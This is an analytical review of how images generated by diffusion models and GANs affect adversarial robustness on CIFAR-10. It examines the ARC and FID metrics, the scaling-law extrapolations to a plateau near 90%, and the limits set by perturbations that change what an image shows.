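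For example, suppose the accuracy is 100% without an attack, 80% at a limit of 1, 60% at 2 and 50% at 3. The accuracy exceeds one half by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Joining these values with straight lines gives an area of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65.

### The ranking of seven generators

Sehwag and colleagues tested ARC by comparing it with the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained only on images from DDPM or one of six GANs.

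| Generator | Source of labels | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | classifier | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | requested class | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | classifier | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | classifier | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | requested class | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | requested class | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | requested class | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

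ARC puts all seven generators in the right order. FID misplaces a generator by 1.7 positions on average, not much better than the 2.3 expected from a random order. Sehwag and colleagues also tried computing FID with features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, because the Inception network that FID normally uses was trained on other photographs, but the average error rose to about 2.6 positions. Ranking generators by the average pixel distance from a generated image to its nearest real one gave an average error of 2.0 positions.

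ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, which a random order would do only once in 5,040 times, so it clearly captures something useful. But the perfect ranking needed some luck. The last three generators are within 1.3 points of one another, and DiffCrBigGAN leads NDA by only 0.3, so repeating the training could easily change their order.

Like FID, ARC predicts how generators rank in robust accuracy better than it predicts the size of the differences between them. StyleGAN and WGAN-ALP differ by 0.77 in ARC and 1.5 points in robust accuracy. E2GAN and DiffCrBigGAN differ by 0.11 in ARC but by 5.9 points in robust accuracy.

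The test also covers only one dataset and one small classifier, trained without real images. It includes only one diffusion model, so it can't show whether ARC would correctly rank different diffusion models. Researchers now mostly choose among diffusion models, and these may be hard to tell apart by ARC because DDPM's value is already close to zero.

Differences in how the images were labeled may explain some of FID's poor predictions. Of the 21 pairs of generators, 9 have the same source of labels, and FID ranks 7 of those correctly. In the other 12, one generator's labels came from LaNet and the other's from the requested class, and FID ranks only 6 correctly, no better than guessing. The image sets also divide by label source in ordinary training without attacks, where the three with LaNet's labels gave 92.3% to 94.8% clean accuracy and the four class-conditional sets gave 84.9% to 91.2%.

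LaNet's labels may have helped by correcting for images that don't show the intended class and by passing on some of what an accurate classifier has learned from the training set. Neither FID nor ARC uses labels, so neither can measure these benefits, which makes ARC's perfect ranking of the generators harder to explain. The unconditional GANs may have produced better images for improving robustness, or the division may be a coincidence among seven generators.

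### What ARC's theorem does and does not guarantee

Sehwag and colleagues justify ARC with a theorem that relates it to the conditional Wasserstein distance $W$. If the classes are equally common in both distributions, then

$$W(\mathcal D,\hat{\mathcal D})\;\ge\;4\,\mathrm{ARC}(\mathcal D,\hat{\mathcal D})$$

The proof pairs each real image $x$ with a generated partner $\hat x$ so that the average distance is $W$. If the two are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker with limit $\varepsilon$ can move both to the point halfway between them, where no discriminator can tell which one it was. The best accuracy is therefore limited by the share of pairs that are farther apart:

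$$\max_\sigma A_\varepsilon(\sigma)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac12\Pr\big[d(x,\hat x)>2\varepsilon\big]$$

Integrating over $\varepsilon$ and substituting $t=2\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mathrm{ARC}\;\le\;\tfrac14\int_0^\infty \Pr\big[d(x,\hat x)>t\big]\,dt\;=\;\tfrac14\,W$$

The last step holds because the average of a distance equals the integral of the probability that it exceeds $t$.

A large ARC therefore proves that a generator is far from the true distribution, but a generator with a small ARC can also be far from it. Suppose that instead of images, the real data are the numbers 0 to 9, all equally likely, and the generated data are the numbers 1 to 10. Every number has moved by 1, so $W=1$. A discriminator can do better than guessing only at 0 and 10, so its accuracy is 55%, and this falls to 50% once the attacker can move a number by 0.5. ARC is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the theorem guarantees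 only that $W$ is at least 0.1.

ARC also differs from $W$ in that it doesn't depend on labels. If a generator's images were indistinguishable from real ones but its cat and dog labels were swapped, ARC would be 0. $W$ would be large because it pairs images only within a class. A classifier trained on those images would confuse cats with dogs.

Measured values also differ from the theoretical ARC. The trained ResNet-18 is probably not the best possible discriminator, which lowers the measured value, and the attack on it may miss some successful perturbations, which would raise it. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that ARC should predict the gain, and the main evidence is the ranking of the seven generators.

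### Class-conditional and unconditional generation

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with EDM, class-conditional images gave higher robust accuracy than unconditional ones at every number of sampling steps. The class-conditional images also had a lower FID each time, but FID can't fully explain the difference in robust accuracy.

Class-conditional images generated in 10 steps have a worse FID than unconditional images generated in 20 steps (2.477 against 1.963), but training with them gives higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%) and higher clean accuracy (90.96% against 89.76%).

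The two settings also differ in where the labels come from. An ordinary classifier with 96.15% test accuracy labeled the unconditional images, while the class-conditional images kept the requested class. If the requested classes are more accurate than the classifier's labels, that could explain why clean accuracy differs more than robust accuracy. In the linear models of Xing and colleagues, wrong labels also matter less as the attack gets stronger.

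But Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring fifth of the images in both settings. This should have removed most doubtful images, leaving less room for label accuracy to differ. Selecting images by the classifier's confidence may also favor typical images more strongly when the classifier itself assigns the labels. Relabeling the class-conditional images with the ordinary classifier and training on them again would separate the effect of the labels from that of the images.

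These results seem to contradict those from the seven generators, where the class-conditional models mostly did worse. The quality of the class conditioning may explain the difference. A GAN that often generates the wrong class produces many mislabeled images, and a strong classifier can correct those labels. If EDM nearly always generates the right class, a classifier's labels would probably add more errors than they correct.

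### Copying

Wang and colleagues computed FID against the training images, so a generator that only copied those images would get a perfect score of 0 without adding any new images.

Images close to the training images can have a good FID without improving robustness. In Gowal and colleagues' measurements, mixup has an FID of 7.71, which is better (lower) than BigGAN's 13.78 and VDVAE's 26.44, but both generators improved robustness at least slightly and mixup did not.

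A copy of the training set would score well on FID even if FID were computed against test photographs. FID compares means and covariances, which are similar for the training and test sets because both come from the same source.

ARC has the same weakness. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from the training photographs. If the two sets are identical, it can't do better than guessing at any perturbation limit, so ARC would be about 0, lower than for any of the seven generators.

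Detecting copies requires comparing individual images, as Gowal and colleagues did with a nearest-neighbor test. If a generator only copied, the nearest neighbor of every image it produced would be a training photograph. By this test, copying doesn't explain why StyleGAN2 images were less useful than DDPM's. The nearest neighbor of a StyleGAN2 image was a training photograph only 0.91 percentage points more often than a test photograph. Gowal and colleagues interpret the difference as slight memorization, but with 10,000 images it is about 1.2 standard deviations, so it could easily be chance.

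The flaw probably hasn't distorted the EDM results either, since Gu and colleagues found no copies of training images among 10,000 images from an EDM trained on all of CIFAR-10. It could become serious if researchers selected generators by FID alone when training on smaller datasets or for much longer, because diffusion models do memorize under those conditions.

### What each explanation predicts about the best generator

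If generated images help because they approximate the true distribution, the best generator should be the one closest to it. The results for FID within EDM and for ARC across the seven generators fit this prediction. Gowal and colleagues tested it more directly. Their WRN-28-10 trained only on BigGAN images reached 43.34% robust accuracy on test photographs, 51.61 points lower than on new BigGAN images. The same architecture trained on DDPM images reached 58.43% on the photographs, a drop of only 5.74 points. These drops correspond to the shift penalty, which was far smaller for DDPM, the more useful generator.

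If the images help by filling gaps in the training data, variety should matter more than the realism of each image. This would explain why the five-step EDM images beat BigGAN's, if their poor FID comes mainly from visible flaws and they keep most of the variety of better EDM images. StyleGAN2 doesn't fit as well, because its images were less useful than DDPM's despite almost equal coverage. The explanation also predicts that the best generator puts more correctly labeled images near class boundaries, which neither FID nor ARC measures.

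Image quality can affect robust accuracy even when the number of images stays the same. With EDM images, robust accuracy changes by only about half a point between 10 and 40 sampling steps, but it is 5.57 points lower at 5 steps than at 20. The classifier sees just as many different images at 5 steps as at 20 and repeats them just as often. The images must therefore do more than prevent overfitting, since any large and varied set would otherwise work about as well.

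The five-step images still give 3.41 points more than training without generated images, compared with 8.98 for the best EDM images, so a little over a third of the gain remains after a severe loss of quality. Preventing overfitting could account for much of that third, since CutMix adds a similar 3.06 points without any generator, though even five-step images contain some of what EDM learned about the true distribution.

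## How the gain grows with scale and where it stops

Wang and colleagues found that, at a fixed network size and training length, robust accuracy levels off after a few million generated images, even though a diffusion model can keep supplying more. Larger networks and longer training raise accuracy further, and Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for how fast it rises. Extending the formula to unlimited images gives a rough answer to whether generated images could replace an unlimited supply of real ones.

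### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on seven sets of generated CIFAR-10 images. Five sets came from EDM with 5 to 20 sampling steps, one from PFGM++, and one from Discriminator Guidance, which steers a diffusion model's sampling with a second network. The sets' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. Each run used 5 to 100 million images and no real photographs. With rare exceptions, training used each image once.

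They then attacked the test images with 40-step PGD and computed the TRADES loss. Slightly rearranged, their main formula for this loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images. The fitted values are $A=6.69$, $\alpha=0.24$, $B=9.89$, $\beta=0.23$, $E=0.48$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\gamma=0.16$.

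The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. Doubling the network's size or the number of images cuts the corresponding term by about 15%. The third term would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Worse images increase this third term because $\gamma$ is positive. They also shrink the second term because $\zeta$ is negative, so adding more of them helps less.

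The two quality exponents come from EDM images with FIDs between 1.82 and 6.79. The formula also predicted the loss well for six-step EDM images, whose FID of 14.26 is about twice the highest value in that range.

Each image appears once in these runs, so using more images also means training longer, and the second term doesn't isolate the value of distinct images. For a WRN-28-10, the formula predicts a gain of 3.9 points when the number of EDM images rises from 20 million to 120 million. Wang and colleagues gained about 3.5 points by training six times longer on the same 20 million. The comparison is loose, because the fit left out small networks trained on large sets, but it suggests that most of the second term reflects training length.

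### Predicting the record model

The network with the record 73.71% robust accuracy has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples. If we take their FID to be 1.65, the three terms are

$$\frac{6.69}{(3.66\times10^{8})^{0.24}}=0.059,\qquad \frac{9.89\times 2.65^{-0.28}}{(5\times10^{8})^{0.23}}=0.075,\qquad 0.48\times 2.65^{0.16}=0.561$$

and the predicted loss is 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own runs:

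$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

This gives 73.6%. The formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so its prediction is roughly a point too low. Rounding in the published parameters could explain the difference, or the real photographs that made up one in eight images in the record run.

More than 80% of the predicted loss is the third term, which no amount of scaling removes at this image quality.

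### The loss that remains with unlimited images

The remaining loss is 0.56 with unlimited images of PFGM++ quality (FID 1.76) and 0.48 with unlimited images at a hypothetical FID of 0. The next table shows the formula's predictions of what perfect images would add at different scales. In every row except the last, the network is the size of the record model.

| Images | Robust accuracy, FID 1.65 | Robust accuracy, FID 0 | Difference in points |
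|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 63.0% | 64.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 71.1% | 74.6% | 3.5 |
| 500 million | 73.6% | 78.0% | 4.3 |
| unlimited | 79.3% | 85.4% | 6.1 |
| unlimited, with an unlimited network | 83.7% | 89.8% | 6.1 |

By these figures, unlimited generated images fall only about 6 points short of unlimited real ones. The record model is about 10 points below the limit for images of the quality it was trained on, so scale currently limits it more than the generator does.

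A second formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to all seven image sets, gives a slightly larger shortfall of about 0.10, or 8 points of robust accuracy. Its constant term is listed as 0.55 at FID 1.76 and 0.52 at FID 0, a difference of about 0.03. Another term for image quality, roughly $(0.007\times\mathrm{FID})^{0.6}$, adds about 0.07 at FID 1.76, and unlimited images don't remove it either.

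The experiment can't show that this difference measures the value of information missing from the 50,000 training photographs. The quality exponents come from a single kind of generator run with different numbers of sampling steps. All the image sets draw on the same photographs, so they differed only in how accurately the sampler worked. The formula assumes that lowering FID the rest of the way to 0 would have the same effect as removing sampling error.

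A better generator trained on the same photographs might close part of that remaining distance. Discriminator Guidance, for example, lowered the FID from EDM's 1.82 to 1.65, though by the formula this would add only about 0.4 points. No generator trained on only 50,000 photographs may be able to close the rest, because the photographs don't contain the necessary evidence. To separate the two parts, one could train generators on different numbers of photographs, match their FIDs, and compare the resulting robust classifiers. The TinyImageNet results show that outside photographs can make a large difference, but the generators there also differed in quality.

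An FID of 0 is also ambiguous, because a generator could reach it just by copying its training images. The formula would predict 89.8% for unlimited copies, whereas training on the originals alone gives about 54% to 57%. The extrapolation makes sense only if an FID of 0 means unlimited new images from the true distribution. Even then, below about 2.3 million images, the formula wrongly predicts that images with an FID of 0 would give less robustness than images with an FID of 1.65.

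Real photographs can also fall short of perfect quality. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) added photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was lower with 500,000 added photographs than with smaller sets, probably because more of them didn't resemble CIFAR-10. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) used a different selection from the same collection, and robust accuracy rose by 1.83 points when the number of added photographs increased from 200,000 to 500,000. An unlimited supply of photographs would match the FID-0 case only if they came from the same source as the training set.

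### The plateau near 90% and the cost of reaching it

The 89.8% in the last row of the table is the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues describe as near 90%. It depends on extrapolating to unlimited scale, to FID 0, and along the line that converts loss to accuracy. That relationship can't stay linear as loss falls, because the line passes 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34. The second formula gives a loss of 0.52 at FID 0, which the same line converts to 87%. A plateau in the high eighties or at 90% fits the data, but no trained network has come close enough to test it.

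Part of the remaining loss of 0.48 comes from label smoothing rather than mistakes. The networks were trained with a target of about 91% for the correct class, and a network that meets this target exactly still has a loss of about 0.09 on every image.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. The record run used about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations. They find that training takes close to $7822\,ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of training images. This figure is high partly because one step of adversarial training takes as much computation as 27 ordinary classifications of the same batch. The best use of computation is to grow the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so $10^{30}$ operations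 would mean a network of almost 3 trillion weights and about 45 trillion small images.

The exact power of ten means little, because at FID 0 the formula gives 88.7% for $10^{30}$ operations and 87.4% for $10^{27}$, a difference of only 1.3 points for a thousandfold change in compute. A safer prediction is that ten times the record's compute would add about 2.4 points at the present image quality.

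Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had found even slower growth in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models and fitted robust accuracy as a constant times compute to the power 0.01. Under this fit, ten times the compute raises a robust accuracy of 60% by only 1.4 points. The formula has no plateau, so it would eventually pass 100%. Extra compute may have helped less than it did for Bartoldson and colleagues because the runs used at most one fixed set of a million DDPM images, so the data couldn't grow along with the networks.

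### Attacked images that no longer show their class

If an attack within 8/255 can make people see a horse as a dog, a network that classifies images as people do will fail on it too. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 test images that their record model misclassified under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the attacked images, each giving a confidence of low or high. The three team members then classified the same images without the attack.

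An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images where the attack failed, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the plateau in their formula. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would reach 85.31%.

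The agreement supports the plateau only weakly, because the raters were few and knew the project. Their accuracy was also only about 25 points higher on the unattacked versions, so they would have missed roughly 11% of these images without any attack. About 3 of the 9.5 points of human error therefore come from small or unclear photographs, not from the perturbation.

A more basic problem is that AutoAttack searched for perturbations that fool one network, not people. Other perturbations of the same size might fool people more often, and an attack on a different network would produce different images. The 90.46% therefore applies to one set of images, whereas the plateau is supposed to hold for networks of unlimited size.

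Other work also suggests that 8/255 is a large perturbation for such small pictures. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognized attacked images as altered more than 80% of the time at that limit, though this doesn't show that they saw the wrong class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) argues that some attacks on CIFAR-100 do change what a picture shows. That note defends a disputed method against a critical evaluation, so its claim needs independent testing.

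It's also unclear whether robust networks make the same mistakes as people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and Lapid (2026) generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two classes. On average, 17 other robust models agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were made to be difficult, but the result gives little reason to expect people and networks to have the same limits.

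A network can still classify an invalid image correctly, because the benchmark uses the original label. The network could learn to classify every image within 8/255 of a certain horse photograph as a horse, including the version that people see as a dog. This becomes impossible only when the attacker can turn images of two classes into the same picture.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, develop this argument formally. Where classes overlap, every classifier makes some errors, and a larger perturbation limit spreads the overlap to more images. For CIFAR-10, they calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy at a limit of 2/255, yet the record model has 73.71% under AutoAttack at a limit four times as large. Either AutoAttack misses a great many successful attacks or, more likely, the calculated bound is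 too low. The principle is sound, but the calculation has to estimate from a small dataset how densely images fill a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the result isn't a reliable ceiling.

Attacks during training can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues ran the usual ten-step training attack on a test photograph of a horse, and the result looked like a cross between a horse and a dog. If the same happens to a training photograph, the network is trained to classify the result as a horse. Removing such images from training might lower the plateau's error without a better generator.

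### Limits that don't come from the data

Later papers have mostly cited the plateau instead of testing it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats it in its review of earlier work. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why its method helps large networks less than small ones.

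That method changes the network's input rather than its training data. It adds random noise to each image, then smooths it with an edge-preserving filter, during both training and inference. A WRN-82-12 trained this way on 50 million generated images, with about 35% of the record model's training compute, reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack. A version of AutoAttack that accounts for the randomness lowered this to 73.00%, slightly below the record. The same network without the preprocessing reached 71.41%, although it trained on three times as many images.

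If the gain is real, a simple change to the input improves robustness more than 100 million extra images do at this scale. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may work partly by hiding gradients from the attack, as some earlier defenses did. They still measured an improvement on smaller networks using a custom attack meant to get around this.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, blame the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, changed the pixels until a network was more than 90% sure that it saw, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting pictures vary, using

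$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. Ten directions with equal variance would give $d=10$.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region's dimension $d$ was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small perturbation can move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension. But in a comparison that included Bartoldson and colleagues' model, even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250.

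The correlation doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the correlation, since robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, so the measurement covers a more extreme part of their regions. Data could still be the cause, because several of the most robust networks in the comparison trained on generated images, which may have shrunk their regions. Measuring $d$ in networks that differ only in the number or quality of their generated images would show whether more data keeps lowering $d$ or whether $d$ levels off far above 10.
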